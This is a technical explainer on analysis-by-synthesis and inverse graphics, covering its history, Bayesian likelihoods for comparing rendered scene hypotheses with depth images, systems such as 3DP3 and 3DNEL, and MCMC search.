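# Analysis-by-synthesis and inverse graphics: can perception be checked by rendering its hypotheses?

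## What does it mean to perceive by inverting a model of how images are made?

In analysis-by-synthesis, a system works out what is in front of it by generating what various possibilities would look like and comparing them with what its sensor recorded. Engineers have built machines that work this way, and some psychologists and neuroscientists think brains do something similar. When the generator is a computer-graphics model of a scene, researchers call the approach inverse graphics. Inverse graphics starts from a picture and looks for the description of objects, lights and a camera that ordinary graphics would use to compute it.

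Most computer vision today uses neural networks that learn from examples to map an image directly to an answer. The older approach of inverting a model of how images are made still attracts interest, partly because it produces an explicit description that somebody else can inspect and render again. This matters for guaranteed-safe AI proposals, which require quantitative assurances about what a system will do.

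### A mug on a table

Suppose a depth camera is pointed at a mug on a table. It records a depth map, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. An inverse-graphics program starts with a scene hypothesis, which in this case proposes a flat table at a certain height and a mug with a certain shape and pose. The pose is the mug's position and orientation, each given by three numbers. A renderer then computes the depth map that the camera would have recorded if the hypothesis were true. Subtracting this prediction from the recording, pixel by pixel, gives the residual. If the hypothesis puts the handle on the right and the real handle is somewhere else, the residual contains a handle-shaped patch of error, because the rendering has a surface where the camera measured the wall behind.

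To turn the comparison into a judgement, the program needs two probabilities. The likelihood is the probability, or for continuous measurements the probability density, of the recorded data if the hypothesis were true. It depends on how noisy the sensor is: an error of two millimetres costs little if the camera is usually off by that much, while a patch of wall where the handle ought to be costs a great deal. The prior is the probability of the scene before anyone looks at the image. Mugs mostly stand upright on tables and do not hover above them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

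P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the scene given the image. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted divisor, P(image), is the same for every scene, so it doesn't affect which scene is most probable. *Inverse Graphics with Probabilistic CAD Models* (Kulkarni, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2014) describes a system in which a random scene generator supplies the prior, a renderer draws the proposed scene, and a comparator supplies the likelihood. Other probabilistic graphics programs from 2013 on have the same three components.

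A small calculation shows why the likelihood alone is not enough. Suppose the camera sees a plain cylinder with no handle in view. On this table, mugs outnumber handleless cups by four to one and are turned at random. A cup would produce this depth map at any angle, but a mug would do so only at the one-sixth of angles where its body hides the handle. The cup therefore gets a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the mug gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.133. Dividing each by their sum gives 60% for the cup and 40% for the mug. The mug is less probable, even though mugs are more common, because so few angles hide its handle. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) gives a similar example, in which several solid objects can project to a circle, but a sphere is the favoured interpretation because spheres are common and look alike from many viewpoints.

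The result is a probability distribution over scenes, in which the mug's 40% is itself spread over all the angles that hide the handle. To choose an action from this distribution, Bayes decision theory adds a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is, and selects the action with the lowest expected loss. Many programs instead report the scene with the highest posterior probability. As Yuille and Kersten note, this amounts to treating every error as equally bad, which is a poor choice for something like position, where an error of a metre is worse than an error of a millimetre.

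### Learning the answer directly

A discriminative model is a function trained to map an image directly to a label or an estimate, without a renderer or any other model of how the image arose. With enough correctly labeled depth maps, a network could learn to output "cup, 60%" for the handleless cylinder without containing any representation of a handle hidden behind a mug.

The best decision depends only on the posterior, so a network that has learned the posterior doesn't need a separate prior and likelihood, as Yuille and Kersten acknowledge. They also concede that some recent networks have trained on so much data that they seem to cope with almost any real-world image. But they argue that when data are scarce, it can be easier to model the prior and the likelihood. They cite 2003 work on edge detection by Konishi and colleagues, in which the Bayesian approach made it easy to adapt an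 algorithm from pictures of house interiors to pictures of the countryside. They also conjecture that responsible AI will need the Bayesian approach, but they offer no test of this.

Another argument for generation comes from Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, writing in *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026). He points out that a classifier can score well by using shortcuts, such as answering "elephant" to grey leathery texture or "cow" to grass, while a model that must generate the whole picture has to get the animal, the background, the light and the shadows right. Geirhos is making the case for large generative video models, which hold no explicit list of objects and poses, so his argument supports generation as a training task but not graphics programs in particular.

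The remaining difference is in the output. A depth map can be computed from the cup's shape and pose, the table and the camera, but not from the label "cup" alone.

### From Helmholtz to 2006

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave a famous early version of the idea in his 1867 handbook of physiological optics. He held that seeing involves unconscious inference. Without noticing any reasoning, a person infers the objects that would ordinarily have produced the present stimulation of the eye. This account treats perception as inference from effects to causes, but Helmholtz offered no probabilities for weighing rival causes and no procedure for testing them.

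The procedure came from speech research at MIT. In *Speech recognition*, Halle and Stevens (1962) proposed that the analyser generates patterns internally, following an adaptable sequence of instructions, until it finds the best match to the incoming signal. This was an alternative to a popular view among linguists, as Halle described it in 1961, that a listener cuts an utterance into segments and looks each one up in a memorised list of the sounds that correspond to phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another. The method already had a name and a working form by 1962. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, compared recorded speech spectra with a series of spectra synthesised inside the analyser. A progress report from Stevens and Halle's group describes running the method on the TX-0, an early MIT computer,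 to measure the formants of vowels, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. Even this early version therefore gave a physical cause of the signal as its output, rather than the label a look-up table would have given.

Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, did something comparable for photographs of blocks. In his doctoral work, he assumed that every scene consists of a few known solids, which the program could stretch, turn and join together. One program reduced the photograph to a line drawing. A second computed each object's position in three dimensions, using the solids, the geometry of the camera, and the facts that blocks rest on things and hide one another. Roberts had to solve a graphics problem along with the vision problem. According to History of Information, in *Lawrence Roberts Publishes "Machine Perception of Three Dimensional Solids"*, the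 same report contained the first algorithm for removing hidden surfaces from a perspective picture.

Bruce Baumgart's 1974 Stanford thesis on geometric modelling for computer vision explicitly treats vision as graphics run backwards. In one demonstration, he put an object on a turntable and recovered its shape by intersecting the cones defined by its successive silhouettes.

Neither man's programs weighed hypotheses by probability, and neither did much of the vision research that followed. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's 1976 algorithm for stereo vision, which finds depth from the views of two eyes, in effect minimised an "energy", the sum of one term that penalised matching dissimilar pixels and another that penalised rough surfaces. Yuille and Kersten describe how theorists later recognised Bayes' rule in such schemes. If E = E(data) + E(roughness) and an interpretation's probability is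 proportional to exp(−E), then it is proportional to the product of exp(−E(data)), which acts as the likelihood, and exp(−E(roughness)), which acts as the prior. The interpretation with the least energy therefore has the highest posterior probability.

The mathematician Ulf Grenander developed a general framework called pattern theory, which he described in *Elements of Pattern Theory* (1996) and other books. In this framework, a pattern is a structure built from elementary parts according to rules and then distorted by random deformations. Analysing the pattern means inverting its synthesis. David Mumford, who worked in the same tradition, suggested in 1992 how the brain might do this. The cortex has a huge number of connections from higher areas back to lower ones. Mumford proposed that these connections carry predictions down, and that the lower areas send back up a residual, which is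 whatever the predictions failed to account for.

*Perception as Bayesian Inference*, edited by David Knill and Whitman Richards in 1996, combined the mathematics with experiments on people. A central tool of this work is the ideal observer, a theoretical perceiver that makes the best possible decisions from the images, given exactly how the experimenter generated them. Comparing people with it shows how much of the available information they use. The ideal observer usually does much better, partly because it is designed for the experiment, while people have adapted to the world outside the laboratory. The field later grew enough to warrant a survey, *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004).

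Because no system can render and compare every possible scene, Yuille and Kersten's *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006) uses fast detectors that respond to low-level cues to propose hypotheses, and generative models to accept or reject them by comparison with the image. Given a letter F, for instance, an edge detector might propose an E, an F or a set of parallel bars. Synthesis selects the F because it accounts for almost every feature in the image. In a photograph of a street scene, a face detector fires on a patch of tree bark, but synthesis rejects the face hypothesis in favour of a model of the tree.

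That paper also contains two qualifications that enthusiasts tend to omit. A strong enough cue may be accepted without verification, and Bayesian inference does not require synthesis. Both matter for judging whether a particular system has tested its answer against the image.

### What is known of human vision

Some illusions are hard to explain unless people are estimating a three-dimensional scene. If a dark patch happens to lie below an object in a photograph, the object can seem to float, as though the patch were its shadow. Yuille and Kersten take such cases as evidence that people can approximately invert the process that forms images when they need to, but they don't think people do it all the time. Someone playing baseball or driving a car needs only the information relevant to the task, and can often get it without reconstructing the full scene.

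Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on faces in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*. They started with a graphics program that randomly samples a face shape and a skin texture from a statistical model of 200 laser-scanned heads, picks a lighting direction and a pose, and renders the result. They then trained a network to take the image and return the shape, texture, lighting and pose in a single pass. They compared it mainly with VGG, a network trained on millions of labelled photographs to identify people. The first network's layers should resemble the brain's face areas if the goal of primate vision is to recover the causes of the image, and VGG's layers should if the goal is to identify the person.

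The neural data came from macaques that looked at 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses each. The monkeys' face areas form a sequence in which cells at the first stage respond mostly to pose, cells at the second respond alike to mirror-image poses, and cells at the third respond to identity from any angle. Yildirim and colleagues measured how strongly each of these three tendencies appeared at each stage, and did the same for three layers of each network. The correlation with the brain was 0.96 for the inverse-graphics network and 0.36 for VGG, none of whose layers behaved like the mirror-symmetric middle stage. The 0.96 compares only a handful of summary numbers, so it does not mean that the network predicts 96% of what the cells do. A separate paper, *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal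 cortex*, also reports a shortfall in classification networks and names generative models as one possible remedy.

People also judged whether two images showed the same person. The second image was sometimes an ordinary rendering, sometimes a grey sculpture with no skin texture, and sometimes a flat texture with the shape distorted. The inverse-graphics network's similarity scores correlated with people's answers at 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55 in the three conditions. VGG did about as well on ordinary faces but significantly worse on the other two. The network also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a normal face lit from the wrong direction, although Yildirim and colleagues had never trained it on hollow faces. Neuroscience News reports in *Inverse Graphics* that a later network of Yildirim's that recovers body shape matched activity in two body-processing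 areas of the macaque brain.

The experiment supports the claim that face perception recovers properties of the scene, but it leaves open whether the brain tests its answer by generating an image, as analysis-by-synthesis proper requires. The graphics program only supplies the training examples. When the trained network looks at a face, it does not render an image or compare one with the input. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that such a test might be useful in dim light or under heavy occlusion. They also used isolated faces, mostly without the clutter of everyday scenes.

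A more general objection to work of this kind is that whoever builds a Bayesian account of behaviour chooses the prior, the likelihood and the loss function, and with that much freedom can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. If a person insists on calling the cylinder on the table a mug, the theorist can make "mug" the best answer by assuming that the person expects more than six mugs for every cup. A different person who says "cup" is also optimal, given a different prior. If so, a good fit is hardly evidence of anything. Some critics go further. Yuille and Kersten's 2006 paper mentions Howe and colleagues, who doubted both the decision theory and the assumption that people estimate physical quantities at all.

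Researchers can test an inverse-graphics model by fixing its free parts beforehand and choosing cases where rival accounts make different predictions. Yildirim and colleagues took their prior over faces from laser scans and fitted only one number in each matching experiment, the weight of shape against texture. They admit, though, that an ordinary network trained to estimate lighting or depth might have reproduced the hollow-face judgements. In *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations*, Egger, Siegel and colleagues used distorted images because all the proposals make similar predictions for typical ones.

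Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) took this furthest in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They trained six networks with the same architecture in different ways, and asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by dissimilarity. No network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other on random frontal views of synthetic faces, so the objection holds for the usual sort of test. They then searched for pairs on which the networks' predictions differed. For synthetic faces in varied poses, the inverse-rendering network and one trained to reconstruct real photographs predicted the rankings best. For photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best.

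So the inverse-graphics account can do worse than other accounts, which answers the objection that it fits any result. How much worse it did is harder to say, because the only inverse-rendering network in the study was trained on synthetic faces. Its poorer performance on realistic faces may be due to its training images rather than its task. None of the six models fully accounted for the human rankings.

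This objection applies less to a machine than to a theory of the mind, because the machine's builder has to write down the prior, the renderer and the likelihood before the image arrives. Anyone with the code can see what they were, though that doesn't show they were the right ones.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People who call a perception system checkable may mean that a person can read its output. If the output is "upright mug, 62 centimetres from the camera, handle at the back", someone in the room can confirm or deny it, and if it is wrong, an engineer can see which part is wrong. A classifier's "mug" is also readable but gives less information. An explicit scene is not always readable, because nobody can picture a surface of a hundred thousand triangles from a list of their corners.

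They may also mean that a program can re-test the output. Given the scene hypothesis and the depth map, a second program can render the hypothesis, subtract the result from the depth map and report the residual. This doesn't require knowing how the first program found its answer or assuming that the answer is right, and it may take only one rendering where the search took thousands. A bare label such as "mug" can't be tested this way, because many different depth maps fit it. But if the second program uses the first one's renderer and noise model, any errors in them will affect the re-test too.

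In the most demanding sense, a theorem bounds the error. It might prove, on assumptions stated in advance, that the mug lies within five millimetres of its reported position, or that the system errs on at most one image in a hundred. A classifier can have such a bound too, since the bound requires neither readable output nor rendering. Passing the re-test does not guarantee that a scene has a bound. The handleless cylinder, for example, passes as both a mug and a cup, with the same residual.

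## How is a proposed scene scored against what the sensor recorded?

Even a correct scene hypothesis gives a rendering that differs from the recording at almost every pixel. *Probabilistic Articulated Real-Time Tracking for Robot Manipulation* (2016), a paper on tracking a robot arm with a depth camera, lists three causes: an inaccurate shape model, objects that the model leaves out, and sensor noise. These causes produce different errors. For instance, an object in front can only shorten a measured distance, while noise can shorten or lengthen it.

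Cai, Plozza and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera*, measured the noise of a small camera that calculates distance from the travel time of light. They took 300 frames of a flat white surface at each distance and angle. Along the line of sight, the readings closely followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which generally widened with distance and tilt. For a surface 2 metres away, their fitted formula for one of the camera's modes gives a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres at a tilt of 15 degrees and 8.1 millimetres at 60 degrees. The edges of objects shifted sideways by around a pixel, in a pattern that a Gaussian fits poorly. Black and metallic surfaces left more pixels with no valid reading. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) describes a related fault at borders, where light from the object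 reaches the sensor at the wrong pixel.

### From a difference to a likelihood

The simplest way to compare a rendering with a recording is to square the difference at each pixel and add up the squares. A likelihood starts instead from an assumption about how the differences arise. If the scene puts a surface at distance d, and the camera's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then a reading y has the probability density

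p(y | d) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − d)² / (2σ²))

If the errors at different pixels are also independent, the likelihood of the whole depth map is the product of these densities. Its logarithm is a constant minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². For a fixed σ, the likelihood therefore ranks scenes in the same order as the sum of squares. But it scales the errors by the camera's accuracy. The same error lowers the log-likelihood a hundred times as much for a camera accurate to 2 centimetres as for one accurate to 20. A program needs that scale to weigh the image against the prior. A likelihood can also use a different σ at each pixel, to follow the noise that Cai and colleagues measured.

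Issac, Wüthrich and colleagues (2016), in *Depth-Based Object Tracking Using a Robust Gaussian Filter*, start from this independent Gaussian model and then reject it for depth images. Real sensors make large errors much more often than a Gaussian allows, and other objects get in the way. Even a few blocked pixels could throw their position estimates far off. Their remedy is to mix in a second distribution:

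p(y | d) = (1 − w) × Gaussian(y; d, σ) + w × uniform(y)

Here w is the probability that a reading comes from something outside the model. Because the source of such a reading is unknown, the second term spreads its probability evenly over the camera's range of roughly 0.5 to 7 metres. This outlier term gives the density a positive minimum, so no single pixel can rule out a scene.

### Five pixels worked through

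Suppose a row of five depth pixels reads 2.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 and 2.00 metres, which looks like a box a metre away in front of a wall. Hypothesis A predicts 2, 1, 1, 1, 2. Hypothesis B shifts the box one pixel to the right and predicts 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. In this example, σ is 0.02 metres, and the outlier term has a weight of 5%, spread evenly over 4 metres.

The hypotheses differ only at pixels 2 and 5. At pixel 5, A matches the reading exactly, so its Gaussian density is at its peak, 1/(0.02 × √(2π)) = 19.95 per metre. (A density can exceed 1 because it becomes a probability only when multiplied by a width.) A's mixture density is therefore 0.95 × 19.95 + 0.05/4 = 18.96. B is off by a metre, or 50 standard deviations, so its Gaussian density is practically zero and its mixture density is just the outlier term, 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The ratio is about 1,517 to 1 in favour of A. At pixel 2, A is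 off by a centimetre, so its mixture density is 16.74 and the ratio is about 1,339 to 1.

Multiplying ratios over thousands of pixels soon gives unmanageable numbers, so programs add the ratios' natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A lead of one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and a lead of 14.5 nats by about two million.

| Pixel | Reading (m) | A predicts | B predicts | A's lead, Gaussian only (nats) | A's lead, with outlier term (nats) |
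|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1 | 2 | 1,225 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2 | 1 | 1,250 | 7.32 |
| Total | | | | 2,475 | 14.52 |

A does better on both scores. But a lead of 2,475 nats means odds of about 10^1075 to 1, which no evidence about a camera could support. The figure comes from evaluating a bell curve 50 standard deviations from its centre. Cai and colleagues checked one of their curves against about a million readings, but that many readings provide almost no information about errors rarer than one in a million.

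This confidence is harmful when a reading is bad. Suppose A is true, but a stray reflection makes pixel 2 read 3.5 metres. A's prediction is off by 2.5 metres at that pixel and B's by only 1.5, so the Gaussian score favours B there by 5,000 nats. Pixel 5 still favours A by 1,250 nats, so the Gaussian score favours the wrong scene by 3,750 nats overall. The score with the outlier term treats pixel 2 as equally unexplained by both hypotheses and still favours A by 7.3 nats.

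The outlier term limits how much one pixel can contribute, but the scoring still relies on the assumption that pixel errors are independent. The Flexx2 has 224 × 172 pixels. If one shared cause, such as a slightly warped table, favors the wrong scene by 0.05 nats at every pixel, the total advantage is more than 1,900 nats.

Even the lead of 14.5 nats is too large for a camera like this one. B differs from A by a sideways shift of one pixel, and Cai and colleagues put the standard deviation of the sideways jitter at 0.86 to 1.65 pixels, depending on the mode. They chose these values cautiously, on the high side, but if each edge of the box jitters independently by about that much, a one-pixel shift provides only 0.4 to 1.3 nats of evidence. More rows of pixels would add evidence, but this row alone barely separates the two hypotheses. The per-pixel score overstates the lead because it has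 no term for sideways error.

### Comparing points in space

Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, describe a system from MIT and IBM that compares points in space. A depth pixel and the camera's geometry together fix a point in three dimensions, so 3DP3 converts the recorded depth map into K observed points y₁, …, y_K. It renders the hypothesis and converts that depth map into K̃ rendered points ỹ₁, …, ỹ_K̃ in the same way. The likelihood of the observed points is

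p(Y | scene) = ∏ᵢ [ C/B + ((1 − C)/K̃) × Σⱼ 1(‖yᵢ − ỹⱼ‖ ≤ r) / (4πr³/3) ]

The formula can be read as a description of how each observed point is generated. With probability C, the point is background and may fall anywhere in a region of volume B that encloses the scene, which gives it density C/B. Otherwise, it falls within a distance r of one of the K̃ rendered points, chosen at random. The symbol 1(…) equals one when the distance between yᵢ and ỹⱼ is at most r, and zero otherwise. Dividing by 4πr³/3, the volume of a ball of radius r, spreads the probability evenly through the ball. The sum is over all the rendered points because any of them might account for the observed one, and the product is over the observed points.

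Suppose C is 5%, B is 8 cubic metres, r is 1 centimetre and there are 10,000 rendered points. An observed point far from every rendered surface has density 0.05/8 = 0.00625 per cubic metre. Each rendered point within a centimetre of an observed point adds (0.95/10,000)/(4.19 × 10⁻⁶), or about 22.7. One neighbour raises the log density 8.2 nats above background, and ten raise it 10.5 nats. As in the five-pixel example, the penalty for an unexplained point is limited.

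The sideways problem largely goes away. Hypothesis B places no box at pixel 2, where the sensor read 1.01 metres, but it does place one at a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring pixels are 5 millimetres apart at that distance, the nearest rendered point is about 11 millimetres from the reading, close enough to account for it when r is 2 centimetres. However, a score with a 2-centimetre ball can hardly distinguish poses that differ by a few millimetres.

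The product has a factor for each observed point, but none for a rendered surface that no observed point supports. A hypothesis containing a mug that isn't there normally still scores lower than one without it, because the imaginary mug hides part of the wall and leaves the recorded wall points unexplained. But where the camera returned no depth, as often happens with black or shiny things, there may be no recorded points to leave unexplained, so adding an imaginary black mug in the gap could barely lower the score.

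Gothoskar and colleagues chose the ball over a Gaussian for speed. Because the ball has a hard limit on distance, the program can look up nearby points and skip all the other pairs, which made it about ten times faster. To account for uncertainty about the objects' shapes, 3DP3 learns a distribution over each object's shape from a few views and averages the likelihood over five sampled sets of shapes. Reproducing a score exactly therefore requires those samples as well as the scene.

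Two years later, much the same group returned to a Gaussian in *Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023), which infers the noise width and the proportion of outliers from each image, along with the scene. They tested whether this was necessary by having the program identify 19 objects from corrupted depth images. Versions that assumed low noise when the noise was high misidentified more of them, because of the same overconfidence as in the five-pixel example.

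### A tolerance that the program adjusts

Inferring the noise width goes back at least to *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2013). One program in the paper reads distorted letters of the kind that websites use to keep out bots. It chooses letters, positions, sizes and rotations at random, draws them, and compares the drawing with the image using a Gaussian at each pixel. The program also infers the Gaussian's standard deviation σ and several amounts of blur, one for each letter and others for the whole image.

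The factor 1/σ in the Gaussian density prevents such a program from making any bad fit score well by raising σ. Each doubling of σ lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per pixel through this factor, so it improves the score only if it reduces the penalty for error by more than that. In the five-pixel example without an outlier term, the best σ is 11 millimetres for hypothesis A and 63 centimetres for B. If each hypothesis has its own best σ, A's lead falls from 2,475 nats to about 20. Averaging over σ, as a full Bayesian calculation would, lowers it a little further.

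An adjustable tolerance therefore removes most of the overconfidence, though more crudely than an outlier term does. B fits three of the five pixels to within 2 centimetres, and a single σ of 63 centimetres describes neither those three nor the other two very well. The inferred σ is also worth reporting along with the scene, because otherwise readers can't tell that B was only the best of the poor fits and that fitting it required assuming errors of more than half a metre.

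The tolerance also helps the search because a blurry comparison raises the score of a letter that is nearly in the right place. In Mansinghka and colleagues' runs, a version with a fixed, sharp renderer got stuck on wrong readings that the adjustable version escaped.

They connect their method to approximate Bayesian computation, a family of techniques for simulators whose likelihood nobody can calculate. The basic version draws a hypothesis from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the hypothesis if the output is within some distance δ of the data. If δ is zero, the kept hypotheses follow the true posterior, but the method keeps hardly any. If δ is very large, it keeps them all and returns the prior. For a long time, δ seemed to be only a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

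Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, showed that accepting approximate matches amounts to assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose the program keeps each hypothesis with probability proportional to an error density, evaluated at the difference between the simulated and real data. The hypotheses it keeps then follow the exact posterior for a different model, in which the real data equal the simulator's output plus an independent error with that density. Wilkinson calls this "exact inference, but for the wrong model". A hard cut-off at δ assumes that the error is uniform up to δ and never larger, which he considers a poor description of most measurements. 3DP3 uses this kind of cut-off in the ball around each rendered point, and its background term allows for the larger errors that the ball excludes.

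Wilkinson's result turns a tolerance into a claim about the world that can be checked. If a program infers a σ of 2 centimetres for a camera whose measured noise is 3 millimetres, then something other than the camera accounts for most of the error, perhaps a bad shape model.

However, an accurate error model isn't always worth the extra computation. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) compares an exact method with an approximate one on a toy problem with a known error distribution. For the same number of simulator runs, the exact method gave samples equivalent to about 2,700 independent draws, and the approximate one gave more than 11,000. This is a good reason to use a rough score during a search, but a weaker one for a re-test, where there is only one scene to score and a better model of the noise is practical.

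### Scoring colour through learned features

A depth camera records geometry, which a renderer can predict well from shape and pose. Colour is harder to predict because it also depends on lamps, shadows, reflections and the camera's own processing. Gothoskar and colleagues tried a version of 3DP3 that compared rendered colours directly with those in the image, but only on simple synthetic scenes. In real photographs, a correct pose rendered under the wrong lighting could score worse than an incorrect pose.

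One solution is to render something less detailed than a photograph. Mansinghka and colleagues' program for finding roads renders a map that marks each pixel as lane, road, left verge or right verge. It reduces the photograph to 20 typical colours and scores each pixel by how common its colour is in the region where the map places it. A small added constant, which the program also infers, keeps an unexpected colour from ruling out a road.

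Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues (2023), in *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood*, use trained networks instead. Their system, 3DNEL, takes its networks from an earlier pose estimator called SurfEMB. For each kind of object, one network reads the photograph and gives every pixel a list of numbers q. Another gives every location x on the object's surface a list g(x) of the same length. Training on synthetic images makes the two lists agree when the pixel shows that location. The probability that a pixel shows location x is then

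P_RGB(x | q) = exp(q · g(x)) / Σ exp(q · g(x′))

where q · g(x) multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the sum below the line runs over sampled locations x′ on the surface. A pixel on a mug's printed logo might point to one small patch, while a pixel on plain red glaze might fit hundreds of places equally well.

3DNEL adds this factor to the 3DP3 formula. An observed point gets full credit only if it lies within r of a rendered point and the part of the object seen in the photograph matches the part rendered there. Without the colour factor, average recall (a measure of how many estimated poses are close enough to the true ones) fell from about 85% to 62% on a standard set of household objects.

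But P_RGB is the probability of surface locations given a picture, while a likelihood is the probability of a picture given the surface. In 3DP3, each term inside the brackets is a proper density, so the total over all possible sets of points is one, whatever the scene. In 3DNEL, the list q at each pixel depends on the whole photograph, and the total over all possible photographs and points is some other number, Z. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the terms "are not properly normalized" and call the score energy-based, in the same sense as the energies of early stereo vision. They argue that Z is finite because a camera can produce only finitely many pictures and the points lie in a bounded region. However, there are too many possible pictures to sum over, so Z remains unknown.

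The unknown Z would cancel when a program compared two scenes if it were the same for every scene, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. According to *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012), which treats the general problem, a normalising constant "can not be ignored" if it changes with the quantity being inferred. Standard sampling methods accept or reject a move by comparing two probabilities, which here would require the ratio of two unknown values of Z. *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) makes the same point about another class of models. Zhou and colleagues use the score without correcting for changes in Z, both to choose poses and to follow objects through video.

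One defense of this is to stop claiming that the score is a likelihood and treat it as a weight for each scene given the image, with the weights scaled to add up to one over all scenes. The result is a valid probability distribution, and it can behave sensibly. For example, 3DNEL finds a single orientation for a red mug when the handle is visible, and a range of equally good orientations when the handle is hidden. But the distribution no longer follows from a stated model of how images arise, so its probabilities need testing against cases with known answers, as a trained network's do.

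A second program that has the networks, settings and sampled surface locations can still recompute the 3DNEL score of a proposed scene and confirm that one scene scores higher than another on the same image. But it can't treat a lead of 14.5 nats as odds of two million to one. The absolute score also means little by itself, because it depends on incidental choices such as the number of surface locations sampled. Doubling that number roughly halves each P_RGB, which lowers every object's score relative to the background.

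3DP3's formula can also generate data, so an auditor can simulate a thousand sets of points from the accepted scene and see whether the real set scores unusually badly among them. 3DNEL doesn't allow this check because it has no practical way to generate the photographs for the comparison. It doesn't predict a colour image, so there is no colour residual to inspect, and an auditor who re-runs its colour score relies on the same networks that may have caused the mistake.

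None of this affects the depth residual, which is computed without a trained network. If 3DNEL places the mug 5 centimetres too close to the camera, the residual still shows a 5-centimetre error.

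## How does a system find a scene that explains the image?

A system can score a scene with one rendering, but it first needs a scene to score, and there are far too many to try them all. Suppose a program has to find a mug in a cube one metre wide, with its position to the nearest centimetre and its three angles to the nearest 5 degrees. There are a million positions and about 187,000 orientations (72 × 36 × 72), or 1.9 × 10^11 poses. A computer that rendered and scored a million poses a second would need about two days to try them all. A second mug squares the number of combinations, and the same computer would need about a billion years.

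A program can do better by starting from a guess and improving it, but the score doesn't always show which way to adjust the guess. Suppose a row of depth pixels contains a box three pixels wide, and the hypothesis puts the box ten pixels too far to the right. Six pixels are wrong, three where the rendering is missing the real box and three where it has a box that isn't there. Moving the hypothesized box one pixel to the left still leaves six pixels wrong, and a pixel-by-pixel score doesn't improve until the two boxes begin to overlap.

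A program that accepts only small improvements gets stuck when it reaches a local optimum, a scene that any small change makes worse even though a very different scene would fit better. For example, an upside-down mug fills nearly the same space as an upright one, so tilting it slightly worsens the fit, although turning it right over would improve it. *Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015), which describes a programming language for inverse graphics, lists clutter, occlusion and noise as causes of local optima. It adds that variables that are independent in the prior can depend strongly on each other given the image. In a photograph, for example, a small mug nearby has the same outline as a large mug farther away. Changing only the size or only the distance spoils the outline, so the program has to change both together.

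### Random changes

The 2013 graphics programs of Mansinghka and colleagues search by trial and error. At each step, the program picks one variable at random, such as a letter's horizontal position, draws a new value for it from the prior, and renders the image again. It then applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which moves from the current scene S to the proposed scene S′ with probability

α = min(1, [P(image | S′) × P(S′) × q(S′ → S)] / [P(image | S) × P(S) × q(S → S′)])

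Here q(S → S′) is the probability of proposing S′ when the current scene is S. The other factors are the likelihoods and priors of the two scenes; P(image) cancels. The q factors keep a scene from being favored merely because it is proposed often.

These programs draw each new value from the prior, so the q factors cancel the priors and leave only the ratio of likelihoods. The program always keeps a change that raises the likelihood. It keeps a change that lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats 13.5% of the time, and accepting some worse changes lets it escape from local optima. But it would practically never accept a drop of 2,475 nats, the gap between the two box hypotheses under the plain Gaussian score. An overconfident score therefore traps the search in local optima as well as distorting the result, which helps explain why adjustable blur and tolerance made these programs more reliable.

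Given unlimited time, the program visits scenes in proportion to their posterior probability, but nobody knows in advance how long is enough for a particular image.

The letter-reading program allows for up to ten letters or digits. Each has eight random variables: whether it is present, which of 36 characters it is, two coordinates, two sizes, a rotation and a blur. Three more variables for the whole image bring the total to 83. If everything else about a letter is already right, a program that changes one variable at a time needs on average 83 × 36, or about 3,000, renderings before it proposes the right character. Mansinghka and colleagues also tried spending a tenth of the steps on testing every possible value of a discrete variable.

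Mansinghka and colleagues tested the program on more than 40 distorted texts, some from websites such as TurboTax and AOL and others they made with heavily overlapping letters. The website texts broke the program's assumptions; TurboTax, for example, used marks that interrupted the strokes of letters, and AOL warped each letter. For each image, the program drew five approximate samples from the posterior and reported the one with the smallest pixel error. It detected 70.6% of the characters. To show how difficult the images were, they also ran Tesseract, a standard program for reading text in images, which detected 37.7%. The results show that a general search method, with no procedure written specifically for letters, can handle dozens of unknowns. They don't establish that random search is the best way to read these images, because Tesseract isn't designed specifically for deliberately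 distorted text.

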